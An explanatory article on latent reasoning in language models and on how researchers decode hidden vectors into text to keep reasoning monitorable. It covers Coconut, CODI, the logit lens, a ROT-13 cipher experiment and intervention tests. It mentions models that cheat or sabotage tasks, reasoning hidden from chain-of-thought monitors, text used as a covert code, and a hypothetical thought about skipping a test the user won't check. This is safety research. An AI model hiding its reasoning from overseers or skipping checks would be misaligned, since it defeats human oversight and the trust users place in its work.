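# Latent reasoning with a readable record: designs that decode or checkpoint a model's hidden thoughts into text

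## Why models reason without words, and two ways to keep a readable record

Latent reasoning is intermediate reasoning that a language model does in hidden vectors, lists of numbers inside the network, without writing it out as text. Most large language models also write a chain of thought before answering, which lets people read the working that leads to the answer. Latent reasoning can take fewer steps than writing, and so less computation, but it leaves an overseer with nothing to read. Several research groups have therefore built systems that do part of their reasoning in vectors and still produce text about it. How much anyone could rely on that text depends on where it comes from and how the model then uses it.

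A language model handles text as tokens, which may be whole words, fragments of words or single characters. It converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers also called a vector, and sends the embeddings through a stack of layers. Each layer takes the vectors from the layer below, uses attention to mix in information from earlier tokens, and computes new vectors. According to Quanta Magazine's *To Make Language Models Work Better, Researchers Sidestep Language*, the last vector to come out of the stack, called the hidden state, holds what the model needs to predict the next token. An output layer turns the hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the program picks one and adds it to the end of the text. The whole stack then runs again, and each run is called a forward pass.

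Each layer can use what lower layers computed for earlier tokens, and it passes its own results up. Only the token that the program picked returns to the bottom of the stack. So if a calculation needs more successive steps than one pass allows, the model has to write down an intermediate result for the next pass to start from. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) gives this example: if John writes 20 pages a day, how long will he need to write three books of 400 pages each? The model writes "3\*400=1200", which every later pass can use, then "1200/20=60", then the answer.

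Developers also read these passages to catch misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper with authors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and other bodies, explains how an automated monitor can read the chain of thought and flag suspicious reasoning, so that developers can block the action or examine it more closely. Models that cheat on a task or sabotage it often write that they are doing so, in phrases like "Let's hack". The paper gives two reasons to expect monitoring to work. The first is necessity. On hard enough tasks a model has to write out its reasoning, for the reason just described, and people can usually understand it because the model learned to write from human text. The second is propensity, a habit of thinking out loud even when the task doesn't require it. The paper treats propensity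 as a much weaker reason, since a model could lose the habit or override it.

Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that even the necessity argument has limits. It shows that some of the reasoning must appear in the text, but not whether that includes the incriminating part. It also depends on the architecture, because a model that can carry a long calculation forward in vectors may not need to write any of it down.

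### Continuous thoughts

One argument for letting a model reason without words is that writing out its reasoning wastes computation. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, mainly at Meta, 2024) argues that most tokens in a chain of thought only make the sentences fluent, while a few require hard planning, yet a standard model spends nearly the same computation on each. Picking a token also discards information. *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) points out that the hidden state determines a probability for every possible next token, but the next pass receives only the sampled token.

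Hao and colleagues named their alternative Coconut, for "chain of continuous thought", and built it on GPT-2, a small early model from OpenAI. It works like this:

1. The model reads the question and then a marker that opens the latent mode. The hidden state at the top of the stack becomes the first continuous thought, z_1.
2. The program does not turn z_1 into a token. It puts z_1 itself into the slot where the next token's embedding would go, and runs the stack again. The new hidden state is z_2.
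3. The loop repeats, so that z_(k+1) = f(z_k, context). Here f is one full forward pass, and the context is the question together with the earlier thoughts, which attention can still reach.
4. After a set number of thoughts a closing marker switches the model back to words, and it writes the answer.

Training is awkward because nobody has a set of correct vectors for the model to imitate. Hao and colleagues started with problems that had written solutions and removed the writing in stages. The model first learned from the full solution. Continuous thoughts then replaced the first written step, then the first two, and so on until no written steps remained. Training scored the model only on how well it predicted the remaining words. This matters for anyone who hopes to read the thoughts later, because a thought is rewarded for helping to predict what comes next and, as Hao and colleagues stress,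 doesn't have to preserve the sentence it replaced. In John's problem, for example, z_1 need not mean "3\*400=1200".

They tested the result on GSM8k, which contains school mathematics problems, and on two sets of logic puzzles, ProntoQA and ProsQA. They made ProsQA themselves, and it requires searching through many linked statements. Each cell below gives accuracy, then the average number of steps, counting both written tokens and continuous thoughts.

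| Method | GSM8k | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | 42.9%, 25.0 | 98.8%, 92.5 | 77.5%, 49.4 |
| Coconut | 34.1%, 8.2 | 99.8%, 9.0 | 97.0%, 14.2 |
| Same staged training, no thoughts at all | 21.6%, 2.3 | 99.9%, 3.0 | 95.5%, 8.2 |
| Answer only | 16.5%, 2.2 | 93.8%, 3.0 | 76.7%, 8.2 |

Coconut takes fewer steps than written reasoning, with six continuous thoughts and a couple of answer tokens replacing 25 tokens of text on GSM8k. On ProsQA, most of the accuracy gain from 77.5% to 97.0% probably comes from the training schedule, because a model that went through the same staged training without continuous thoughts reached 95.5%. GSM8k is better evidence that the thoughts contribute something, since accuracy was 34.1% with them and 21.6% without. Even so, Coconut is less accurate on GSM8k than a model that writes out its reasoning.

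Vectors may also permit a different style of reasoning. Hao and colleagues interrupted Coconut after its first thought on one ProsQA puzzle and made it continue in words. Its leading candidate for the next step had a probability of 0.33. When they interrupted it after the second thought instead, the leading candidate was on a different branch and had a probability of 0.87. They interpret this as a breadth-first search, in which one vector keeps several paths open, while writing a token would have committed the model to one of them.

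Latent reasoning is hard to train without stages. When Hao and colleagues skipped them, Coconut scored 14.4% on GSM8k, below the model that answers directly. Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026) found a likely reason in *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought*. They trained GPT-2 to use six latent steps with only the final answer as a guide. Nearly all of the training signal reached the first step, and the other five hardly learned. So the latent reasoners in this family that work were trained at some point on human-readable solutions, and a decoder might therefore find familiar steps inside them.

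Recurrent depth is another route to latent reasoning. The model runs the same block of layers several times before it produces its next token. Quanta Magazine describes an eight-layer network with four layers in the repeating block. Running that block 25 times gives the network an effective depth of 104 layers.

### How much a vector can hold

Part of the appeal of vectors is that they can carry far more information than tokens. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log2(100,000) bits, or about 17. A vector of 4,096 numbers, each taking 16 bits, can carry up to 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits, nearly 4,000 times as much. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) uses the same calculation for a vector of 2,560 numbers and reports a ratio of about 2,700.

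Both figures are upper limits rather than measurements. A token in real prose carries far fewer than 17 bits because grammar and sense make words predictable. For the vector, Chen and colleagues replace the 16 bits per dimension with an unknown number of reliable bits, and they warn that a latent state may also contain noise, chance correlations and content that has drifted away from anything the model learned from language.

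In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) measured how much of a vector's theoretical capacity a language model can use. They froze the model and adjusted a single input vector until the model could reproduce a passage of text from it with at least 99% of tokens correct. For Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, the vector has 2,048 numbers and a theoretical capacity of 32,768 bits. The longest passages the model could restore were 512 tokens, and the vector reduced the model's uncertainty about the text by about 2,120 bits, roughly 6% of that capacity. Ordinary use is lower still, because an optimiser spent many steps building each of these vectors for one passage, while a model that reasons in vectors has to produce each thought in a single pass.

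If a 65,536-bit vector were full, writing out its contents would take nearly 4,000 tokens, even at the maximum of 17 bits each, and a translation of a dozen words would omit almost all of it. But a dozen words would be plenty if the model used the vector only to pass on the number 1200. We can't tell from the vector's size how much of it the model uses, only that it has ample room for things a short translation leaves out.

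### Opaque depth

Bandwidth concerns how much one step can pass to the next. An overseer also has reason to care how many steps a model takes before it produces anything readable. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026), from Google DeepMind, defines opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through an interpretable intermediate step. In its simplest form, this is a count of layers.

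When a model with 16 layers writes an ordinary token, information passes through 16 layers between one readable output and the next, so its opaque depth is 16. If the model uses six continuous thoughts, six passes produce z_1 to z_6, and a seventh turns z_6 into a written token. That makes 7 × 16 = 112 layers with nothing to read in between. If the model wrote six tokens in place of the six thoughts, it would still run through 112 layers, but no unreadable stretch would be longer than 16.

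Layer count is only a rough measure of depth, because "layer" has no fixed meaning and some layers do more than others. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead count how many simple operations, each on at most two numbers, must happen one after another. Adding up n numbers takes about log2(n) rounds, since the additions can be done in pairs, so a wider layer also counts as deeper. Finding the shallowest version of a large network is intractable, so they compute an upper bound. It is 4,490 for Google's Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters and 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter version.

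Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has since refined the measure. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) gives an approximate formula for a standard model, L × (4 log2 d + log2 S + 17), where L is the number of layers, d is the width of the vectors, S is the length of the text in tokens, and both logarithms are rounded up. For 16 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers and a text of 1,024 tokens, this gives 16 × (48 + 10 + 17) = 1,200 for one pass, and 8,400 for the seven passes that six continuous thoughts require. Sheffield and colleagues found no open-weight chain-of-thought model above 17,000. Our small 16-layer model would pass that figure with fourteen continuous thoughts. Looped models multiply depth in the same way, by the number of loops. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra may be a looped model, according to some press reports.

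Depth limits how much serial reasoning could stay hidden, but it doesn't measure how much is actually hidden. Even when the figure is low, the written chain of thought may be impossible to follow. The figure also depends heavily on what counts as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat continuous thoughts as unreadable in their calculation, but note that the logit lens, which applies the model's own output layer to a hidden vector, might make them readable. If that kind of decoding counted, the 112 layers above would fall back to 16 without any change to the model.

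Sheffield and colleagues count a point in the computation as a readable bottleneck only if the model learned to produce human language there in its original training, its outputs there stay within that language, and nobody has since modified the model to treat the words as another kind of data. Text that runs in parallel with a hidden state does not reduce the depth, because the long path through the hidden state remains.

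### On the path or beside it

The rule separates two ways of keeping a readable record. With a text checkpoint, the model must express its state as text that its later reasoning then uses. With translation, a decoder, meaning any learned component that turns a hidden vector into text, produces the record, while the model continues reasoning from the vector itself. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) describes two similar options for developers who want to keep relying on monitoring. They can intervene in training to keep a model's reasoning monitorable, or train a second model to translate it.

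In the problem about John's books, a model with a checkpoint thinks in vectors for a while, writes "1200 pages in total", and continues from those words. If an overseer changes them to "1000 pages in total", the answer should change from 60 days to 50. With a translation, a decoder may print the same words, but the model will still answer 60 if the overseer edits or deletes them, because the decoded text doesn't feed back into the model.

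A checkpoint therefore lowers opaque depth, unlike a translation, which leaves it unchanged. If the 16-layer model had to write down its state after every two thoughts, the longest unreadable stretch would be three passes, or 48 layers. This holds only if nothing but the text is carried forward. In an ordinary transformer (the architecture behind nearly all current language models), later tokens can still attend to the vectors of earlier thoughts, so the reasoning can bypass the checkpoint unless the design blocks this.

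*Full-bandwidth Transformer* (2026) describes a model that uses both channels at once. At every step the model writes a token as usual, and the program also blends the top hidden state into the next input. The text has no gaps, but the chain of hidden states is also unbroken from the first token to the last, so Sheffield and colleagues assign such models a very high depth. Even at a billion parameters, these models match or come close to standard models trained on roughly 1.5 times as much text. A developer could adopt the design and still show users what looks like an ordinary chain of thought.

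Checkpoints give up some of the benefit of latent reasoning, because each one forces the state through a channel of at most 17 bits per token. Translation keeps the full benefit and takes extra work only when someone wants to read the reasoning. But text isn't trustworthy just because the model uses it to reach the answer. Sheffield and colleagues imagine a model that encodes its hidden state as a long block of text at each step and then rebuilds the state from the text. If training rewards accurate rebuilding strongly enough, the words can become an arbitrary code for the numbers in the hidden state. The system would then still be doing latent reasoning, and an overseer who read the words literally would misunderstand it.

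### Accurate, complete, used

Decoded text is faithful if it states what the hidden state contains and what the model used to reach its answer. This definition combines three questions, and evidence that settles one may be irrelevant to the others. Suppose a decoder prints "1200" when applied to a continuous thought in John's problem.

The decoded text may not reflect what is in the vector. The number 1200 might be present there, but the decoder is also a trained model. It may have computed the number from the question, if the question is part of its input, or produced it because that kind of number usually comes next. Chen and colleagues approached this problem by training one shared decoder to recover the written steps from the frozen hidden states of several latent reasoners. They report that the reasoners whose steps it recovered best were also the most accurate on the problems, which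 is decent evidence that the information is in the vectors.

A decoded record can be accurate but incomplete. In their hint experiments, Ferreira and colleagues add a sentence to the problem in which the user suggests an answer, such as "I think the answer is 60 but I'm curious to hear what you think". The vector might then hold both 1200 and the user's suggestion. A decoder trained only on arithmetic would correctly print "1200" but leave out the suggestion. Written reasoning has the same problem. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores coverage separately from legibility because a trace can be easy to follow and still lack part of the reasoning. Completeness is the hardest of the three to establish for a vector, because a tester has to think of what might be missing before looking for it.

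A step is load-bearing if removing or altering it changes the answer. To test this, one has to alter the vector, for instance so that it encodes 1000, and see whether the answer changes to 50. If the model still answers 60, it got there some other way, perhaps from the user's hint. Korbak and colleagues suggest the same kind of test for written chains of thought, which can also turn out to have no effect on the answer. With a text checkpoint, the later reasoning at least receives the words, but the model may ignore its own note and work from the original problem, which is usually still in view.

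An overseer may not need a yes to all three questions. Monitorability, a narrower property, is how well someone can detect a given behaviour, such as reliance on a hint, from what the model exposes. Partial text is enough if it reveals the behaviour, but even accurate text that the model's answer depends on is inadequate if it omits the hint.

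## Reading continuous thoughts with the model's own vocabulary

Translating a hidden vector doesn't always require a new decoder. The logit lens, which a blogger who writes as nostalgebraist described in 2020, uses the output layer that the model already has. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026), which uses the lens to study a latent reasoner on chains of calculations, gives a formula equivalent to this one:

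p(v) = softmax(W_U · LN(h) + b_U)_v

Here h is the hidden vector and v is one token in the vocabulary. LN (layer normalisation) rescales the vector to a standard size. W_U is a matrix with one row for each token. Multiplying it by the rescaled vector gives every token a score, or logit, which is higher the more closely the vector lines up with that token's row. b_U then adds a fixed amount to each score. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing by the total. Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, "24", "28" and "!", with scores of 5, 3 and 1. The powers of e are about 148.4, 20.1 and 2.7, which add up to 171.2, so the probabilities are about 87%, 12% and 2%.

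The lens works well on continuous thoughts because they come from the model's final layer, where it would normally pick a token. It therefore shows which tokens the model would most likely have written if the program had required text at that point. Researchers can also apply the lens to lower layers and successive positions to see when a number becomes readable. If the correct values appear one after another, the model is probably working step by step, whereas a value that appears unusually early suggests a shortcut.

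The lens produces a ranked list of tokens for any vector, even one made of random numbers, because the probabilities always add up to 1. Each entry is a single token, so an idea that takes several tokens to write will show up as a fragment at best. A vector can also hold information that later passes use but that hardly raises any token's score. A number that ranks high on the list may play no part in the answer, and the only way to find out is to change the vector and see whether the answer changes.

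### CODI: one model as teacher and student

Shen, Yan and colleagues reported in *CODI* (2025) that the lens works well on their latent reasoner of the same name. Like Coconut, CODI produces six continuous thoughts before it answers. Shen and colleagues suspected that Coconut's staged training made it forget part of what it had learned, so they trained CODI in a single stage by self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own behaviour when it has more information.

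The same network trains on each problem in two roles. As the teacher, it receives the question and the written steps, and learns to predict the steps and the answer. As the student, it receives only the question, produces its continuous thoughts, and learns to predict the answer. Training also makes the student's hidden vectors more similar to the teacher's at one token, the colon in "The answer is:". The answer comes immediately after that colon, so the vectors there should contain the result of the model's reasoning.

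The total loss, which training tries to minimise, is α·L_teacher + β·L_student + γ·L_KD, where the Greek letters are weights:

- L_teacher measures how badly the model predicts the written steps and the answer. For each token it takes minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, and then averages over the tokens.
- L_student is the same measure for the answer alone, after the continuous thoughts.
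- L_KD, for "knowledge distillation", is the average absolute difference between the teacher's vector and the student's vector at the colon, taken over all layers. Only the student learns from this term, so the teacher's vectors don't drift towards the student's.

Shen and colleagues removed the last equation from the written steps because the teacher could otherwise copy its answer from there, and its vectors at the colon would hold little information about the rest of the reasoning. For a model built on GPT-2, keeping that equation lowered accuracy on GSM8k from 43.7% to 31.7%, and leaving out L_KD lowered it to 24.5%.

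CODI scored 43.7%, compared with 34.1% for Coconut, and reached 99% of the accuracy of a GPT-2 model that wrote out its steps. It took 0.062 seconds per problem, while the written version took 0.17 seconds. On a larger base model, Llama-3.2-1B, CODI reached 90% of the accuracy of written reasoning.

None of the three losses specifies what an individual thought should contain. The student's state at the colon has to resemble the teacher's, but the thoughts before it can take any form that produces that state. So if the thoughts contain recognisable steps, the model learned to store them without being directly trained to do so.

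### Walt's miles

In one problem that Shen and colleagues decoded, Walt walks 4 miles on Monday, 6 times as many on Tuesday, and 41 miles in total from Monday through Wednesday. The task is to find how far he walked on Wednesday. The written solution is 4 × 6 = 24, 4 + 24 = 28, and 41 − 28 = 13. The table lists the most likely tokens under the lens at each position, omitting duplicates that differ only by a space.

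| Position | Likeliest tokens | Matching step |
|---|---|---|
| Marker that opens the latent mode | 24, 16, 26, 21 | 4 × 6 = 24 |
| z_1 | punctuation | |
| z_2 | 28, self, 32, 24 | 4 + 24 = 28 |
| z_3 | punctuation | |
| z_4 | 28, self, 32, 30 | |
| z_5 | punctuation | |
| z_6 | 28, self, 32, 30 | |
| Written answer | 13 | 41 − 28 = 13 |

The two intermediate results appear in the right order, each at the top of its list, but only as bare numbers, with no multiplication sign and nothing to indicate that 24 is Tuesday's distance. Shen and colleagues looked for the missing operands in the model's attention, which shows how heavily each position draws on earlier ones. At the opening marker, where 24 appears, the most attended tokens include "4" and "6". The reader still has to infer the multiplication, which is a reasonable guess because it is the obvious way to get 24 from those numbers.

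Shen and colleagues checked how often this happens across the problems that CODI answered correctly. They counted a result as decoded if it was among the five most likely tokens. The decoded results matched the reference solution 97.1% of the time when there was one intermediate result, 83.9% when there were two and 75.0% when there were three. (Walt's problem counts as having two, since the last equation yields the answer.) The rate falls faster than it would if each result had an independent 97.1% chance of being decoded, which would give about 94% for two results and 92% for three.

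These figures cover only the problems that CODI answered correctly, which are fewer than half of them for the GPT-2 version. An overseer wouldn't know in advance which answers were right, so the figures don't give the chance that a decoded trace is correct on a new problem.

The decoded numbers may also be only part of what the thoughts contribute. To test this, Shen and colleagues trained an ordinary GPT-2 to write out the kind of sequence the lens recovers from CODI, such as "20, 7, 27", before its answer. It scored 34.0%, or 35.7% when the sequence also included operators. CODI scored at least eight points higher, and they conclude that its thoughts carry richer information than the intermediate results. That may be right, but CODI also had a different training signal, which could explain part of the gap.

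In an independent reproduction, neverix found the same alternation as in Walt's problem, with every other position decoding to punctuation (*neverix's shortform*, a series of informal notes on the forum LessWrong). Later calculations tend to attend to the unreadable positions rather than to the readable ones before them. This suggests that the model computes a number at one position and stores a copy at the next, in a form the lens can't read. If so, an overseer who ignored the punctuation would miss the numbers the model had stored for later calculations.

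### Looking for a whole solution

A single match is weaker evidence than a complete chain, because a small number can appear in a list by chance. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, therefore looked for entire solutions. They studied GPT-2 Small models trained with Coconut and CODI, each using six continuous thoughts, on GSM8k and on the logic puzzles ProntoQA and ProsQA. On the puzzles, both models usually gave the same answer without any continuous thoughts, so decoding those thoughts would have explained little. Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched for solutions only in GSM8k, using the 1,194 test problems with a usable reference solution.

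Their search works backwards:

1. Apply the lens at every position and keep the ten likeliest tokens.
2. Start from the correct answer and look among the tokens at earlier positions for the numbers that the last step combines.
3. If one of those numbers is itself the result of a step, look further back for the numbers that produced it.
4. Count the solution as found only if every number in it turns up, and in the right order.

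In one problem, Carmen takes 10 minutes to solve a crossword and 5 to solve a sudoku, and she solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The reference solution is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40, and 30 + 40 = 70. Someone who knew the problem could follow Coconut's decoded thoughts almost line by line. In the first thought, "3" and "10" rank second and third, behind a marker that normally comes before an answer. "30" ranks first in the second thought. The third decodes to an end marker, a full stop and "whereas". "5" and "8" rank second and third in the fourth thought, and "40" ranks first in the fifth. "30" reappears in second place in the sixth, just before the addition that uses it.

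Many GSM8k problems have more than one valid solution, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe accepted any from a list, with a median of five per problem. They ran the search once with only the tokens decoded from the model, and once with the numbers in the question available as well. These are the shares of problems in which the search found a complete solution:

| Model and tokens searched | Right answers | Wrong answers |
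|---|---|---|
| Coconut, decoded tokens only | 65% | 24% |
| Coconut, question's numbers allowed | 93% | 36% |
| CODI, decoded tokens only | 8% | 4% |
| CODI, question's numbers allowed | 71% | 24% |

CODI rises from 8% to 71% because its readable thoughts contain results but not the numbers from the question used to compute them, as in Walt's problem. Coconut's thoughts contain both, which makes Coconut easier to read, although it is the less accurate of the two models.

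The models also differ in which thoughts hold calculations. An expanded version of *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* did not find CODI's alternating pattern in Coconut. In a CODI model built on Llama-3.2-1B, some thoughts held calculations and others didn't, but the two kinds alternated less regularly. A monitor trained to look for calculations at certain positions in one latent reasoner would have to be retrained for another.

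Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested whether the search was flexible enough to find a solution in almost anything by looking for solutions to other problems with the same number of steps. Even with five attempts per problem, the search succeeded only 7% of the time for Coconut and 2% for CODI. This is good evidence that the lists aren't full of accidental solutions. However, the control is a little lenient when the question's numbers count, because a solution to another problem will seldom use the numbers in this one. An incorrect solution built from the question's own numbers would have been a stricter comparison.

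### Right answers and wrong ones

The search found a solution far less often when the model got the problem wrong, but this doesn't necessarily mean that wrong reasoning is harder to read. The search looks for the correct solution, which a model that made a mistake may not have followed. It also starts from the correct answer, which was among the ten most likely tokens at the answer position for only 46.5% of Coconut's wrong answers and 49.9% of CODI's.

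Sometimes the mistake is legible. In one problem, Bailey starts with some money, receives $5 a week for 8 weeks and ends up with $100. She must have started with 100 − (5 × 8) = $60, but Coconut answered 140. The lens shows 40 at the second thought, and at the fifth it ranks 140 first and 60 eighth. The model evidently calculated the allowance correctly, then added it instead of subtracting. An overseer reading the top of each list would have caught the error, even though Dilgren and Wiegreffe's search counts this as a problem where the correct solution is present. They offer this as an example and don't measure how often wrong reasoning is readable, which is the figure an overseer would most want.

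With the question's numbers allowed, recovery also fell as problems got longer. For Coconut, it fell from 99% on two-step problems to 79% on four-step problems and 38% on five-step problems. For CODI, it fell from 85% to 50% and then 20%. The five-step figures are based on only 13 and 20 problems. All the percentages cover only problems the models answered correctly, so the models could still solve longer problems even when most of their reasoning could not be recovered.

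Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that the individual failures they examined didn't imply incomprehensible reasoning. In a problem about three people's crabs, Coconut skipped one addition and combined three numbers at once, which was valid but not on the list of solutions. In another problem, the reference solution wrote 30% as 30 ÷ 100, while the model seemed to store just "30". In a third, an intermediate result of 21 was missing, but "210" and "2100" were both in the list decoded from the last thought. The two researchers regard their recovery rates as a lower bound on how interpretable the models are.

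That is a fair reading for the problems they tested. But the method needs a worked solution to search for, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe acknowledge that it can't discover a line of reasoning nobody anticipated. Six thoughts with ten tokens each give an overseer 60 tokens to interpret, including "whereas" and "David". An overseer with a reference solution can easily pick out the tokens that matter, but one who has no idea what the model was thinking could interpret the same list in many ways.

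### A cipher with a known translation

Both studies compared decoded numbers with a solution from outside the model. They couldn't compare them with the model's actual reasoning, because nobody has a transcript of a continuous thought. In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, Fang and Marks (2025) studied a setting where a transcript does exist. They trained a model to write its chain of thought in ROT-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that "Paris" becomes "Cnevf".

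The model still writes every step as text, so this isn't latent reasoning, but the enciphered text stands in for reasoning that people can't read. Fang and Marks could translate it back into English, but they withheld the cipher from their decoding method to test whether it could recover the meaning from the hidden vectors alone.

They started with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, an open-weight model that ordinarily reasons in English. They collected its responses to a large set of user prompts, converted the reasoning into the ROT-13 cipher, left the final answers in English, and fine-tuned the model on about 85,500 of these examples. Then they wrote 50 test questions, partly with the help of another model. One was to name the capital of the state where the first American woman in space was born, which requires the model to identify Sally Ride, then California, then Sacramento. The model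 answered 72% of the questions correctly while reasoning in ROT-13.

The decoding pipeline has four stages:

1. The model answers a question, reasoning in ROT-13, and the program saves its hidden vectors.
2. The logit lens reads the vectors at layer 58, well up the stack but not at the top. At each position the program keeps the likeliest token if its score passes a threshold, and drops repeated words.
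3. A small language model, Llama-8B, receives the resulting string of words as a "corrupted" transcript and tries to reconstruct a legible paragraph.
4. A larger model, Llama-70B, compares the paragraph with the true reasoning and rates their similarity from 0 to 10.

At the final layers, the lens would print fragments of ROT-13, because the model is about to write them. At intermediate layers, the vectors are closer to the English word that the model is encoding, and the match was best around layer 58. Fang and Marks also used probes for particular people and states, built from ordinary English text. These responded most strongly where the cipher text discussed the same person or state. The model apparently still reasons in something like English and encrypts the result late in each pass.

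Fang and Marks plot the grader's scores without giving exact figures in the text, and they describe the accuracy as substantial. Transcripts from layer 58 scored much higher than those from layer 40. Averaging over layers 54 to 62 improved the scores only a little, but the threshold in stage 2 improved them significantly. For comparison, the grader also rated transcripts from unrelated questions and the raw cipher text.

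A general similarity score can hide serious errors. For the question about the first American woman in space, the string of words from the lens was easy to follow, with Ride, California and Sacramento all in sensible places. But Llama-8B turned it into a paragraph stating that Ride was born in Sacramento, which is not in the original reasoning. It also gave her birth year as 1951, which is correct but appears in neither the reasoning nor the lens output. The small model seems to have added the year from its own knowledge, so even this correct fact misrepresents what the reasoner had written.

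Another question is about the US Secretary of State in 2009, and the model's written reasoning names Hillary Clinton. The lens also produced the fragment "Cond" several times. Llama-8B expanded this into Condoleezza Rice, serving under George W. Bush, and switched to Clinton only later in the same paragraph. Rice did hold the office until January 2009, so the fragment may show that the model was considering her without writing it down, or it may be noise. If the model was considering her, the lens picked up something the written reasoning left out, and the grader would have marked it down for the mismatch. A transcript is a good check on whether a translation recovers what a model wrote, but it can't show what else the vectors contained.

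### Why the cipher is easier than a continuous thought

ROT-13 works letter by letter, so every encrypted word has exactly one English equivalent, in the same place in the sentence. The lens only has to identify the word the model is about to encrypt. A continuous thought has no such equivalent. It may cover a whole step, part of one or several at once, and on Hao and colleagues' interpretation of Coconut, it may hold several alternative paths. In such cases, there may be no single sentence that correctly translates it.

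Nothing in the cipher model's training pushed it to give up its English representations, either. Fang and Marks trained it to imitate its own earlier responses with a simple substitution applied, made only a limited kind of change to its weights, and left the output matrix alone. They acknowledge that this may have preserved much of the original model's internal organisation, and that a model which developed its own code through reinforcement learning (training that rewards good results) might not map onto English so neatly. Training in Coconut and CODI changes how the model uses its hidden states, and favours states that lead to correct answers whether or not they are close to any word's representation.

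Finally, the cipher model still passes its reasoning forward as written tokens. Each pass only has to work out the next piece of text, and the model's opaque depth is the same as an ordinary model's. A latent reasoner can build on one vector after another with no text in between, so its vectors never need to resemble words. The ROT-13 experiment shows that text unreadable on the page can be fairly readable in the model's layers. This is encouraging for vectors that were never going to become text, but it doesn't show that they can be read the same way.

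### Why arithmetic flatters the lens

School arithmetic suits the logit lens because the lens ranks single tokens, and an intermediate result such as 24 or 70 is usually a single token. The training data also helps, because Shen and colleagues trained the main version of CODI on solutions reduced to bare equations, and the reference steps for checking it were equations too.

Matching a thought to a single vocabulary token breaks down when a number needs more than one token. Dilgren and Wiegreffe had to let the first non-zero whole number stand for the rest, so "5" counted as a match for 0.5. An overseer couldn't accept that match, because 5 and 0.5 are different amounts. The ROT-13 transcripts have the same problem, with the year 2009 appearing as "200" and 1905 as "190".

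Larger models show the same pattern on suitable tasks. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) applied the lens to DeepSeek V3, an open-weight model, while it processed a row of meaningless dots before answering. The task was to add two numerical facts, and both numbers and their sum were readable at the positions of the dots. With a different kind of lens, fitted separately to the model, each value was most readable at the same layer and position, and accuracy was within two percentage points of the first lens's. So the method isn't limited to GPT-2 or to models specially trained in latent reasoning. But the researchers knew the hidden content would be a number, so they could restrict the lens to number tokens and check whether the top one was correct.

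Most reasoning that an overseer would worry about doesn't have that form. If a thought amounted to "the user won't check this file, so I can skip the test", the lens might list "file", "check", "user" and "test", in order of score. A model that had decided to run the test because the user would check the file could produce the same four words. A reader can't calculate how these words are related, as they could in arithmetic, where few operations lead from 4 and 6 to 24.

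## Testing whether the decoded thoughts do any work

A vector can contain a correct step that the model never uses. In John's problem, a decoder might correctly read 1200 from a thought while the model computes the 60 days from the question instead, because the question is still in its context when it answers.

Information can also stay readable after it stops affecting the answer. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, studied yes-or-no questions that a latent reasoner answered sometimes yes and sometimes no. When they scored the two answers with the model's own output layer, one dominated from the early thoughts onwards. When they used a probe on the same thoughts, both answers had substantial support until the last step. Someone relying on the probe would think both answers were still possible when one already dominated at the output layer.

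### What each intervention can show

Suppose a model solves John's problem with six thoughts and answers 60. Researchers can test whether those thoughts are load-bearing in four main ways.

| Change | If the answer stays at 60 | If the answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the thoughts | The model can manage without them | It needs something in those positions, perhaps only their presence |
| Replace them with noise of equal size | Neither their content nor their usual form matters | It needs vectors of a familiar kind, or their content |
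| Swap in thoughts from another problem | It doesn't need what they hold about John | It was probably using their content |
| Edit one step, from 1200 to 1000 | It got the answer some other way | An answer of 50 shows that it used the number |

A vector's size, or norm, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. To make noise the same size as the original thought z, researchers draw a random vector r and rescale it to r × ‖z‖/‖r‖. Some also swap in a constant, which is the same fixed set of thoughts for every problem.

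The harsher changes can break a model in ways unrelated to its reasoning. Deletion shortens the input, so *The Weight of Silence* (2026), which tests latent reasoning in chess, adds a length-matched version of deletion as a control. Zeros may be unlike anything in the model's training data. In *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (2026), a model that answers questions about images began repeating itself when its thoughts were set close to zero, so its accuracy collapsed. Replacing the same thoughts with noise hardly changed its answers.

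Accuracy stays the same if as many answers go from wrong to right as from right to wrong, so several studies report the flip rate, the share of answers that change.

### Vectors that are needed but interchangeable

The clearest case of a misleading deletion test comes from Wei, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CALR*. They examined Render-of-Thought (RoT), which turns written solutions into pictures during training, passes the pictures through an image encoder, and teaches a language model to produce vectors like the encoder's. They compared it with DLR-SFT, which also learns from pictures of solutions but builds its thoughts from a fixed set of codes, and with their own system, CALR. The table gives each system's accuracy, in per cent, on the same 300 GSM8K problems.

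| Condition | RoT | DLR-SFT | CALR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 43 | 53 | 64.3 |
| Thoughts deleted | 1 | 51 | 0.8 |
| Noise of equal size | 1 | 52 | 1.7 |
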